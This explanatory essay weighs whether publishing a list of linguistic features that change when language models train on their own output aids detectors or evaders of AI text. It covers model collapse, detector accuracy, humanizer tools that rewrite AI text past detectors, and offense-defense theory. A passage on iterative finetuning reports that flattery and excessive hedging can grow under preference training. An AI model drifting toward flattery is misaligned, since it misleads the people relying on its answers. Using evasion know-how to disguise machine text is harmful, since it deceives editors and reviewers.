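# Publishing which features of AI-generated text grow or fade under self-training: does it help detectors or evaders?

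## AI text, detectors and the question of what to publish

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, and they use some words and constructions more often than human writers do, and others less often. A feature is any property of a text that a researcher can count, such as the rate of questions, passives, or hedges like "perhaps". Teachers, journal editors and conference organisers use these differences, mostly through software, to judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. A detector is a program, or a practised human reader, that makes this judgement. An evader is someone who wants AI text to get past a detector.

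*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026) reports that when five small models were repeatedly trained on their own output, some features of their writing multiplied while others vanished. Its ethics statement concedes that this finding could in theory help evaders. Evaders could use a published list of these features to learn which habits to hide, detector builders could use it to learn which habits to look for, and people who assemble training data could use it to keep machine text out. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both protective and harmful ends, and which use prevails depends a good deal on how the text is produced and how detectors work.

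### How models write, and how their text returns to training

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given everything so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

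Language models write poorly when they always go for the most probable text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried this with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, and got bland prose that fell into loops. One sample repeated the name of a Mexican university until the sample ended. Each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next one. Drawing tokens at random from the full probability distribution produced text that drifted into nonsense, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together make up a sizeable share of the probability.

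Common practice is somewhere in between. A setting called temperature, when below 1, shifts probability towards likelier tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. All three make rare tokens less likely or exclude them, so generated text already contains slightly fewer of them than the distribution the model learned.

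Self-training means training the model on its own trimmed text. The researcher samples a batch of texts from the original model (generation 0), trains the model on the batch, samples from the result, and repeats; each round is one generation. Rare features can then disappear by chance alone. If a construction appears in one text out of 5,000, a batch of 3,000 texts will contain 0.6 examples on average and has about a 55% chance of containing none. A model that learned only from a batch without the construction would have no evidence that it exists.

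Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, analysed the simplest case, in which each generation exactly copies the frequencies in its batch. A value missing from one batch never returns, and the process is certain to end with a single value repeated forever. Language models are less prone to this because each round of training starts from what the model already learned, but chance still pushes them towards less variety.

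The same researchers used the term model collapse for the general process in which the output of one generation pollutes the training data of the next and the models drift away from the original data. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They tested this on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, by repeatedly training it on machine-written continuations of Wikipedia text. Its performance on real text got worse, but only slightly when they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each round.

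Researchers disagree about how much model collapse matters outside the laboratory, partly because they do not agree on what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of the collapse literature, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. For example, an image model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another looked at the same figure and said it was not collapse because the error had stopped rising.

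Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many catastrophic forecasts assume developers discard all their earlier data after every round, which developers don't do. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points to numerous studies in which error stays bounded as long as generated text is added to human text instead of replacing it. But the critics still consider the loss of rare material a real threat, and this is the milder problem that a list of fading features bears on.

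Generated text gets back into training data by accident, through the web, and on purpose. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in language models' training data. After correcting for detector errors, they estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, a share that had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The estimate was 33% for pages only in English and around 6% for .gov and .edu sites. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the deliberate use of generated data as a way to meet the growing demand for training material. In both cases the text comes from many models and is mixed with human writing, so an experiment in which a model is trained only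 on its own output is an extreme case. Such an experiment is more useful for finding the direction of change than its size.

### Three ways of detecting AI text

The oldest automatic approach uses a language model as a measuring instrument. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text of L tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)]

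The score is low when the model gave high probability to the words in the text. Machine text tends to score lower than human text, so a low score is evidence that a machine wrote the text.

An unusual subject can mislead detectors that rely on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot asked for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. A model that has not seen the request assigns a very low probability to "capybara" next to "astrophysicist", so the text passes for human. The paper's detector, Binoculars, divides the text's log-perplexity by a measure of how unpredictable one model's predictions are to a closely related model on the same text. An odd topic raises both numbers, so its effect largely cancels out. Binoculars needs no training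 on examples of AI writing, and in 2024 it caught over 90% of ChatGPT samples while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000.

It has become less reliable. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) found it barely better than chance at separating US government prose from AI rewrites of the same passages. However, they had asked for rewrites in an exaggerated AI style, which is not how most people use a chatbot.

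The more awkward weakness is that people also write predictable prose. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. The essays that every detector flagged had markedly lower perplexity. Those detectors are out of date, but a narrow vocabulary still makes any text more predictable.

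A trained classifier learns whatever separates texts labelled "human" from texts labelled "AI". The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) explains how one commercial detector does this. For a human document, the builders generate an AI counterpart with closely matching content, so that the classifier can't separate the two by topic. They then run the classifier over a large pool of human texts, collect the ones it wrongly flags as AI, generate counterparts for those too, and train it again.

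A detector can be trained without anyone specifying which features matter, and its builders may not know which ones it uses. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) instead built a classifier that uses only 284 countable features, so that people can inspect how it reaches its decisions.

Detectors have trouble with text from models they were not trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained detectors on scientific abstracts and AI rewrites of them. When the training data included rewrites by the model version being tested, the typical detector caught 99.9% of that model's rewrites. A detector whose training rewrites came only from Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of rewrites by a new Meta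 model.

Some people detect AI text very well, while others do little better than guessing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine people to sort articles, half of them human and half AI. The four who seldom used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet were confident in their answers. They mistook fancy words or a neutral tone for signs of AI. The five who used chatbots heavily for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and rarely flagged a human one. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

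The five readers looked for particular words ("crucial", "testament") and formulaic structure, but one of them caught only 17% of articles from a newer model because that reader relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Human readers are the only detectors that can use a published list of features without adapting it.

### Why false alarms dominate

A detector's true positive rate is the share of AI texts that it correctly flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. To work out how likely it is that a flagged essay came from a machine, a teacher also needs to know what share of all the essays checked are AI-generated.

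Schnell imagines 10,000 essays, of which 1%, or 100, come from AI, and a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 95 of the AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about 16% of the essays it flags come from AI. The table repeats the calculation for lower false positive rates, keeping the other numbers the same.

| False positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
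|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.02% | 95 | 2 | 98% |

It is generous to assume that nothing else changes, because a stricter threshold normally misses more AI text. On the 300 articles Russell and colleagues used, Binoculars caught 67% of the AI articles at its ordinary setting and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the human ones. At its strict setting, it caught 40% and flagged no human articles.

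Vendors mostly accept missing some AI text to keep false accusations rare. Turnitin, whose software many schools use, told NPR for *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) that avoiding false accusations matters more than catching all AI writing. The 0.02% in the table comes from Nakajima and Mizuno, who sent Pangram 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, of which it flagged one. Pangram also missed most rewrites by the new Meta model. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) likewise reports very low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT. When the researchers also counted the label "mixed" as AI use, Pangram's rate was much higher and GPTZero's rose only a little. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when they counted "mixed" and accepted its less confident verdicts as well.

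False positives and missed AI text harm different people. An author whom a detector wrongly flags has to contest the verdict and may lose a publication or a grade. Undisclosed AI text that goes undetected harms the reviewers and editors who take it for the author's own work. Publishing a list of these features could help evaders without raising detectors' false positive rates. Detectors would instead miss more AI text, which is harder to notice.

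### What a paper can release, and who might use it

Papers on AI text differ in how ready their results are to use. A general finding, such as "self-training changes some kinds of grammar more than others", gives a reader little more than a place to look. A list of features with numbers is readier to use because it includes the specific constructions and how far each one moved. A working tool or dataset is readier still, since someone can download and run it. Hans and colleagues released the code for Binoculars, and Russell and colleagues released their articles with the readers' judgements and explanations.

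Liu's feature table belongs in the middle. It compares later generations with generation 0 of the same model, not with human writing, so a feature can double in frequency under self-training and still be rarer than it is in human prose. Evaders and detector builders both need to know how machine text differs from human text, and the table shows that only indirectly.

Casual evaders, such as students with an essay due, are unlikely to read computational linguistics. They can more easily buy a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text so that it reads, or scores, as human-written. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes social media videos, some of them advertisements, that promote humanizers to students.

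The companies behind these tools have more use for technical knowledge and already have more of it. *DAMAGE* (2025) audited 19 humanizers and sorted them into three tiers by fluency. Wang and colleagues describe public leaderboards that run 11 to 14 humanizers on the same texts each month and publish how commercial detectors score the results. A company with this feedback may not care why a rewrite passes. Customers also have accuracy to worry about. In October 2026, each of the 11 tools on one leaderboard changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any.

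Detector builders can train a good classifier without a list of features, as Pangram's method shows. A list might still help them explain a flag to the person accused of using AI, or decide what to check when a new model appears.

People who assemble training data have a different job from all of these. They need to know how much machine text a collection contains and which constructions are becoming scarce in it, and they judge millions of pages at a time. When a detector wrongly flags a human page, they lose that page but no one is accused of anything, so they can tolerate far more false alarms than a school can, provided the alarms fall more or less at random. If the alarms cluster on one kind of human writing, as they did on the non-native speakers' essays, a filter meant to protect the variety of the data would reduce that variety.

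## Which features grow and which fade in self-training experiments

Liu used five models that anyone can download: GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts); three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion; and OPT, with 1.3 billion. All five are small and old by current standards. The self-training ran to generation 10, with 3,000 texts of 256 tokens per round, all starting from a fixed set of 32 sentence openings. Each round continued training the model from the previous round, and Liu added no human text at any stage.

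Liu picked 17 features before measuring any changes and gave each one a structural depth from 0 to 3, the number of nested grammatical relations a sentence needs to contain it. Discourse markers (connectives like "however" and "moreover") have depth 0 because a writer can add them to almost any sentence. Hedges, em-dashes and exclamation marks also have depth 0. Regular past tenses such as "walked" have depth 1. A passive such as "the door was painted" has depth 2 because it needs an auxiliary verb and a rearrangement of who does what to whom. The only feature at depth 3 is the subjunctive, as in "if she were here".

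Some of these assignments are debatable. Em-dashes have depth 0 and parentheses depth 2, although writers use both to set off an aside. Irregular past tenses like "went" are one level deeper than regular ones because irregular verbs tended to appear in embedded clauses in a sample that Liu annotated.

### What changed in GPT-2

The table shows how much each feature's frequency changed in GPT-2 between generation 0 and generation 10.

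| Structural depth | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Discourse markers +126%, hedges +44%, em-dashes +29% | Exclamation marks −99% |
| 1 | Regular past tenses +80%, sentence-opening conjunctions +19% | Coordination ("and", "or") −14%, quotation marks −15%, semicolons −64%, colons −65% |
| 2 | Adverbial clauses +2% | Relative clauses −28%, irregular past tenses −52%, passives −56%, parentheses −57%, question marks −92% |
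| 3 | None | Subjunctives −53% |

The average changes for depths 0 to 3 are +25%, −10%, −47% and −53%. By the end, GPT-2's output resembled a bad student essay. One sample from generation 10 opens "However, some argue that while some experts are taking steps" and continues at length without a full stop. Liu offers it as an example of prose with no embedded questions, although it contains one, "how quickly humans can adapt". The experiment counted question marks, so it missed questions embedded in statements.

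Most of the change came early. Question marks were 79% less frequent by generation 2. Passives fell to a third of their starting rate by generation 4, then rose back to 45% of it. Subjunctives, parentheses, semicolons and relative clauses also fell and then recovered a little. This pattern is a problem for Liu's explanation that each round's loss makes the next one worse.

Liu then tested whether depth predicts how fast a feature fades. Let φₜ be a feature's frequency in generation t divided by its frequency in generation 0. The rate λ is the slope of the straight line that best fits the logarithm of φₜ over time:

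log φₜ ≈ constant + λt

A growing feature has a positive λ, so if deep features fade, depth and λ should correlate negatively. Liu calls λ the decay rate and reports positive correlations. The rank correlation between depth and the 17 changes in the table is about −0.38, while Liu's figure for GPT-2 is +0.373. Liu evidently calculated the published figures using the slope with its sign reversed, so a positive correlation means that deeper features fade faster, or at least grow more slowly.

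Across all five models, the correlation between depth and fading is 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement between the two rankings and 0 is none. The correlation between fading and a feature's frequency in generation 0 is 0.225. Liu concludes that structure matters more than rarity, which is the usual explanation for what model collapse removes. Depth still explains only about 29% of the variation in the rankings.

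The sign of the frequency figures is also hard to interpret. In GPT-2 the correlation between frequency and fading is −0.194, which Liu describes as the wrong sign for the rarity account. If the convention is the same as for depth, the sign is right, because it means rarer features faded slightly faster. The pooled figure of 0.225 would then mean that more common features faded slightly faster across the five models.

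### Why deep structures might fade

Liu summarises the proposed mechanism in one equation, meant as a rough guide and not as a model fitted to the data:

dφ/dt ≈ −α · d · φ + β · σ · φ

Here d is structural depth, σ measures from 0 to 1 how much a feature depends on random sampling, and α and β are positive constants that differ between models. The first term reduces a feature's growth in proportion to its depth. The second increases the growth of features that appear mainly when the software picks tokens at random.

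The depth penalty arises because a model must produce every element of a structure to complete it. A passive, for example, needs a form of "be" and then a participle. If the model produces each required element with probability p, it completes a structure of depth d with a probability of roughly pᵈ. With p at 0.9, that is 90% at depth 1, 81% at depth 2 and 73% at depth 3. The batch therefore contains too few deep structures, and the shortage grows when the next model trains on it.

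The multiplication explains why deep structures are rarer than shallow ones, but not why they should keep getting rarer. A model that has learned how often passives occur in its training text should produce them at about that rate, apart from chance variation. Something must make each model produce deep structures less often than they occur in the text it learned from, and Liu does not identify what. GPT-2 produced passives more than twice as often when it always took the most likely token as when it sampled, so cutting off unlikely tokens during sampling, an obvious possible cause, should make passives more common.

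That comparison comes from how Liu measured σ. Liu divided each feature's rate under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, by its rate under nucleus sampling, then subtracted the result from 1 and set any negative σ to 0. Discourse markers appeared 0.08 times per 1,000 tokens under greedy decoding and 1.60 times under nucleus sampling, so their σ is 0.95. The idea is that random sampling puts many uses of "however" and "moreover" into the batch, the next model learns to use them more, and the excess builds up.

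Exclamation marks fell by 99%, though they should have been a perfect example of this growth. They have depth 0, and GPT-2 never produced one under greedy decoding, so their σ is 1. Liu argues that they started out too rare, at 1.03 per 1,000 tokens, for the upward loop to get going, and counts this as confirmation of the hypothesis, but it is hard to agree.

Hedges started at 1.16 per 1,000 tokens and grew by 44%, so the threshold would have to lie in the narrow gap between the two, but the equation has none. A simpler explanation is that all 32 openings were plain statements and GPT-2 drifted towards essays, where people seldom exclaim or ask questions. Liu accepts that this drift may have made some of the declines larger, but points out that the pooled correlation rises to 0.567 without exclamation marks and question marks.

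### How firm the list is

The GPT-2 result is not statistically significant on its own. With 17 features, a correlation at least as strong as 0.373 in either direction would occur by chance about 14% of the time (p = 0.14). Liu repeated the GPT-2 experiment three times, for six generations each, and got correlations between 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.42 at the same point in the main run. One of the repeats used the same random seed as the main run (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so its correlation should have been close to 0.42.

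The larger models give stronger correlations, each significant at the 5% level. OPT's correlation is 0.563. The other models' averages show where the correlations come from.

| Model | Correlation of depth with fading | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.373 | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.609 | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.498 | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
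| Pythia-2.8B | 0.705 | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

Of these four models, only GPT-2 lost a large share of its depth-2 features. Pythia-2.8B, the largest, has the highest correlation because its surface markers multiplied, while its deep features barely changed. The phrase "Deep syntax dies" in the paper's title is therefore a poor description of Pythia-2.8B, though it fits GPT-2.

Individual features are even less dependable. In Pythia-1.4B, four of the six depth-2 features rose: question marks by 44%, irregular past tenses by 18%, adverbial clauses by 59% and parentheses by 723%. Liu attributes the rise in parentheses to a drift toward forum-style text full of brackets. Passives fell by 50% in the same model, much as they did in GPT-2.

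Liu says in one passage that 12 of 17 features have a clear direction across the five models, and in another that 10 do. By either count, the uncertain features include exclamation marks, question marks, colons, semicolons and parentheses, which are the five that fall most steeply in GPT-2. The lower count also treats both kinds of past tense as uncertain. An evader or detector builder who relied on the largest changes in the GPT-2 table would be choosing the features least likely to change the same way in another model.

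Some checks did support Liu's claim. Each feature's rate, averaged over the five models, correlates with depth at 0.66 (p = 0.004). Liu also defined five new features and fixed their depths before measuring them. The correlation was positive in all three models tested, although five features are too few to prove much.

In the most important control, Liu trained GPT-2 for the same number of rounds on fresh human-written web pages instead of machine text, and the correlation between depth and fading dropped to 0.039. So extra training alone does not seem to cause the depth pattern. The control is weaker evidence about single features. Their slopes ranged from −0.022 to +0.046 per generation, which Liu calls near zero, but over ten generations +0.046 compounds to a rise of about 58%, more than hedges or em-dashes gained from self-training. A slope of −0.022 compounds to a fall of only 20%, so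 the control gives much stronger support for attributing the large falls to self-training than the modest rises.

The rises also depend on how the model samples. When Liu let GPT-2 draw from its full probability distribution for five generations, depth-2 features fell by 26.5% and the depth-0 and depth-1 groups by about 11% each. With much tighter trimming than in the main run, nearly all features fell. Under the proposed mechanism, the freest sampling should have favored surface markers most.

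### Rarity as the rival explanation

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, favor the rarity explanation. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, for ten generations with 50,000 passages per generation, and repeated each condition with five random seeds. Each generation started from the original model, so only the text carried over.

They tracked 50 grammatical constructions and measured diversity by entropy, which is high when a model uses many constructions evenly. By generation 10, LLaMA-2 had kept 32% of its original diversity in the rarest quarter of the constructions and 88% in the most common quarter. More common constructions tended to survive more generations, with a correlation of 0.73.

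How long a construction lasted also depended on its function. Rhetorical questions, clefts ("it was Anna who called") and other constructions that depend on context or the speaker's intention lasted 4.2 generations on average. Passives and comparatives lasted 6.1, and basic sentence patterns 8.7. Context-dependent constructions also tend to be rare, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of function and rarity.

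Part of the disagreement with Liu probably comes from what each study counted. Liu's 17 features mix words, punctuation and grammar, and some of the rarer ones are surface markers that grew. An effect of rarity is more likely to show up among the 50 grammatical constructions that Guo, Wu and Yiu counted. They also used larger models and far more text per round, and their repeats gave consistent results, so their evidence on rarity deserves more weight. Both studies found that passives became less common, and their findings on questions partly agree.

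There is also another way to read one of Liu's best pieces of evidence. Regular and irregular past tenses were about equally common at the start of Liu's experiment, so Liu argues that only depth can explain why regular forms grew by 80% while irregular forms fell by 52%. In the 7-billion-parameter models, irregular verb forms declined by 42.7% because the models made them regular. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by generation 3, while very common forms like "went" lasted much longer. Children and adult learners make similar changes to irregular forms, which can be explained without a theory of sentence structure. Liu counted regular past tenses by looking for words ending in "-ed", so a change from "wrung" to "wringed" would have raised the count.

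Liu's results also differ from other findings on vocabulary. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, an early study of the subject, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) put OPT-350M through six rounds of self-training on news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. Word variety fell in every round on all three tasks. In stories, most of the loss came at the first step, from human writing to the first model's output. Variety of sentence structure also ended well below the human level in stories and summaries, and mixing in fresh human text helped only a little. The study measured overall variety, so it could not show which constructions were disappearing.

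Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. After six rounds of training on its own output, the model repeated more phrases and used a smaller vocabulary, though the experiment used only 80 texts per round. In Liu's GPT-2 run, by contrast, the share of different words in each stretch of 100 rose from 89% to 98%. That is very unusual for English, since normal prose almost always repeats words like "the" and "of" several times in 100 words.

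A likely cause is the repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens already in the text. Liu applied one when generating each batch, so every new model learned from text that avoided repetition. The penalty might also explain part of the feature list, because passives repeat forms of "be" and question marks and brackets are the same few tokens each time, while connectives and regular past tenses come in many different words. Em-dashes rose, which does not fit this explanation. The human-text control could not have revealed the problem, because its penalised text never became training data, and Liu reports no test that isolates the penalty.

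### Whether self-training amplifies habits at all

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that self-training mostly doesn't strengthen a model's habits, so Liu's growing features matter less to detectors than they would if such growth were the rule. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. The researchers gave models a trait, such as flattery, hopelessness or superstitious optimism, by training them on a small set of examples. They then trained each new generation on the previous one's output and had another model score the strength of the trait out of 100. They counted a run as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

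Only 12 of 270 runs that trained on documents met this standard. In most, the trait held steady or faded. Amplification was also hard to reproduce. When the researchers repeated 170 amplifying chat-training runs with new random seeds, 43 amplified again, and when they also retrained the first model, only one did. Strong amplification usually ruined the writing, and one "lucky" model ended up producing little except emojis.

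These runs mostly restarted from the original model each round, whereas Liu's continued from the previous round's model. Roe and colleagues also tried document training without restarts and found no amplification, although hopelessness did grow in some chat-training runs without restarts. These results don't test Liu's directly, because they concern personas rather than punctuation. But they are a reason to expect that a single run will exaggerate how regular these changes are, and so are Liu's three weak repeats.

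The exception was preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. Traits grew reliably when the researchers kept training a model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model, and the text often stayed readable. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. The researchers suggest that developers watch for traits human raters may reward, including excessive hedging. A commercial model could therefore come to hedge more and more through its users' ratings rather than through the loop that Liu studied.

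### What the list reveals about a current model

Liu suggests that the familiar signs of AI writing are features that survived the same process, even in models that never went through deliberate self-training. If that were right, the list would describe current chatbots fairly well. Comparisons between AI and human text support part of the list and contradict the rest.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared 13 models with large collections of human text. The AI text opened sentences with "However" 3.3 times as often as the human text and used parentheses 23% as often, which matches Liu's list. But it used hedges only 83% as often and em-dashes 18% as often, while Liu lists both as growing. The findings are compatible because Liu measures change from generation 0 rather than from human text, but someone who used Liu's list to identify AI text would wrongly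 treat frequent hedges and em-dashes as signs of AI for many of these models.

The choice of human text strongly affects these comparisons. Mahapatra's main comparison collection, the Pile, includes computer code and has about five times as many parentheses as the other collection, Dolma. The same AI text could therefore appear to have too few parentheses compared with the Pile but a normal number compared with Dolma.

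Results from other studies are just as mixed. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that language models use passives at about half the human rate, which agrees with Liu. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) likewise found more brackets in human texts, but more adverbial clauses in texts that a model had revised. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), the models used more questions and relative clauses than journalists, although both are on Liu's list of fading features.

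Genre accounts for some of this. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that a few features, such as longer words, appeared in every model and genre, while others appeared only in particular genres, such as fiction or academic prose. Because Liu's samples are essay-like, they cannot show which features depend on genre.

Researchers also disagree about where the AI style comes from. Mahapatra argues that it comes from how models learn and generate text, not from the later tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, because four base models did not differ significantly from their tuned versions. However, four pairs is a very small sample, and in one of them the average overuse of features rose about thirteenfold after tuning.

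Mahapatra also trained small models with an added reward for spreading their probabilities more evenly. The paper's recommended setting raised the average feature rate from 63% to 78% of the human rate, but it also raised perplexity from 48 to 787, so the model became much worse at predicting text. The average can also be close to the human rate when some features are much too common and others have vanished. The experiment shows that the training objective can change style, but it is far from showing that the objective causes the style of today's chatbots.

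*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) points to tuning instead, because em-dash rates differ so much between companies and versions. When told to avoid em-dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 per 1,000 words, while the newer GPT-5.4 used 0.29 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used none. A developer can evidently change a well-known sign of AI writing from one version to the next, and no one could have predicted the size of the change from a list drawn from GPT-2.

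Developers of current models mix in human text and filter model output, but Liu did neither. Liu expects the changes to go in the same direction when human text is mixed in, but did not test this. In experiments by Guo, Wu and Yiu, keeping only the 70% of passages that scored best on quality tests cut the loss of irregular verbs from 42.7% to 15.3%.

An outsider could therefore reliably learn only a little from the list. Fewer passives and more connectives are reasonable guesses about an unfamiliar model, since independent comparisons with human writing agree. The list gives no dependable direction for questions, parentheses, em-dashes and hedges, and no usable rate for any feature. Someone with access to the model can get both by generating some text and counting, which takes less work than repeating Liu's experiment and works for the model and genre they care about.

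## Theories of when publication helps attackers or defenders

Evaders and detector builders can both read a published feature list, so its effect depends on which group can do more with it. Researchers who study dangerous science have identified factors to consider in such cases, including who would have had the knowledge anyway and whether a defence exists. Computer scientists have a mathematical theory of a narrower problem, how people behave once they learn the rule used to judge them.

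### Who would have had the knowledge anyway

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a framework for judging whether publishing research will do more to promote misuse or to prevent it. The framework leaves out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so a bad result under it is not by itself a reason to keep a paper secret.

These theories begin with counterfactual possession, which means that someone would have had the knowledge even if the researchers had not published it. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from one another, in which case publication does little for them. It also does little for detector builders if they would have found the signs of AI-generated text on their own.

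Much of Liu's list was already public, since Liu describes connectives, hedges and em-dashes as the signs that detection researchers already use. The new parts are the ordering by structural depth and the loss of questions, passives and subjunctives over the generations. These are less well supported, and comparisons with human writing had already partly revealed the pattern in passives. Anyone with access to a model can also count the features of its text directly, so both sides can easily discover them independently.

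One of Liu's less obvious findings mainly helps defenders. While GPT-2 was losing its passives and questions, the usual summary measures of complexity rose. The average depth of its sentence trees increased by 45% and its average word length by 25%. Liu predicts that a detector tuned to such averages will get worse as models train on more of their own output, though the paper does not test a detector. Evaders gain little from the finding because they would need text from a heavily self-trained model, and that text reads badly.

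Shevlane and Dafoe reject two common arguments for publishing a risky paper, that another group would soon have published the same thing and that the paper adds only a little to what is in print. Any group can make these arguments about any paper, so a field that accepts them will publish everything. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also recommend judging a whole line of research rather than a single paper, because later work may remove the weakness that makes the first result harmless.

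Liu's list of changes in GPT-2 is close to useless to an evader in 2026. A custom of publishing a new list for every new model, with human rates alongside, would be far more useful to both evaders and detector builders, and under Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, researchers should assess that custom. The rule is sensible for setting norms, but it is unsuitable for estimating what one paper changed, because nobody can take back the signs that were already public.

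### Who can put the list to use

Publication helps attackers only if they can absorb the research and apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe say this depends on whether attackers read and understand such work, whether the paper contains everything they need, and how easily they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. They call the last factor transferability.

Liu's list lacks much of what an evader would need. It doesn't give the features' rates in human text, which an evader would aim to match, or a way to change AI text without spoiling it.

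A list of features has about as high a transferability between attack and defense as it can. Shevlane and Dafoe's example of low transferability is a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A list of features needs hardly any conversion, because "machine text has few passives" is equally informative to someone trying to detect machine text and someone trying to disguise it.

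Evaders still have more work to do than detector builders. A builder can add one more feature to a classifier that already uses hundreds, but an evader has to shift enough of those features to change the classifier's output, usually without knowing how much each one counts. This advantage shrinks when the detector is a teacher or an editor, who can keep only a few signs in mind.

Publication makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to apply a finding but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this group the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls into it depends on what the researchers release. Ready-made code extends the zone down to people with almost no skill, while an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had extends it up to nearly everyone else in the field.

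A student with an essay due probably couldn't use Liu's list, and a humanizer company probably doesn't need it, since the company can already see how detectors score its output. Hobbyists and small toolmakers fall between the two, since they can read a table and write a program but would not repeat Liu's experiment. However, they can count a model's features directly instead, so few evaders need this particular list.

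Publication may help more defenders than evaders, because many teachers and editors could look for a sign that someone described to them, but few would count features in thousands of texts to find it. However, students could read the same plain-language summary as their teachers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers, so a published list isn't necessarily harmless just because humanizer companies already know more.

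### Whether a fix exists and how far it spreads

The remaining factors concern the defence. Publication helps defenders more when it prompts more people to work on a solution, an effective solution is possible, and that solution is easy to spread.

All of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a given flaw themselves. Security researchers therefore tend to publish flaws after giving the software's maker some warning, and Shevlane and Dafoe think the case for this is reasonable.

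Flaws in locks, by contrast, can be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a computer security background published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant replacing the locks building by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often more like the locks, because it exploits social habits that are useful and hard to change. For example, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication helps misuse more than protection in a significant fraction of AI research, and that this happens more often than in computer security. AI researchers who borrowed software disclosure norms,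 as several did when releasing text generators, needed to show that the same conditions held for AI.

They are also wary of treating detection as the solution. An attacker can train a generator against a detector. In tests of Grover, an early generator of fake news, the articles its detector let through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. Even a detector that works may be impractical to deploy because of its cost, the surveillance it requires or its false alarms.

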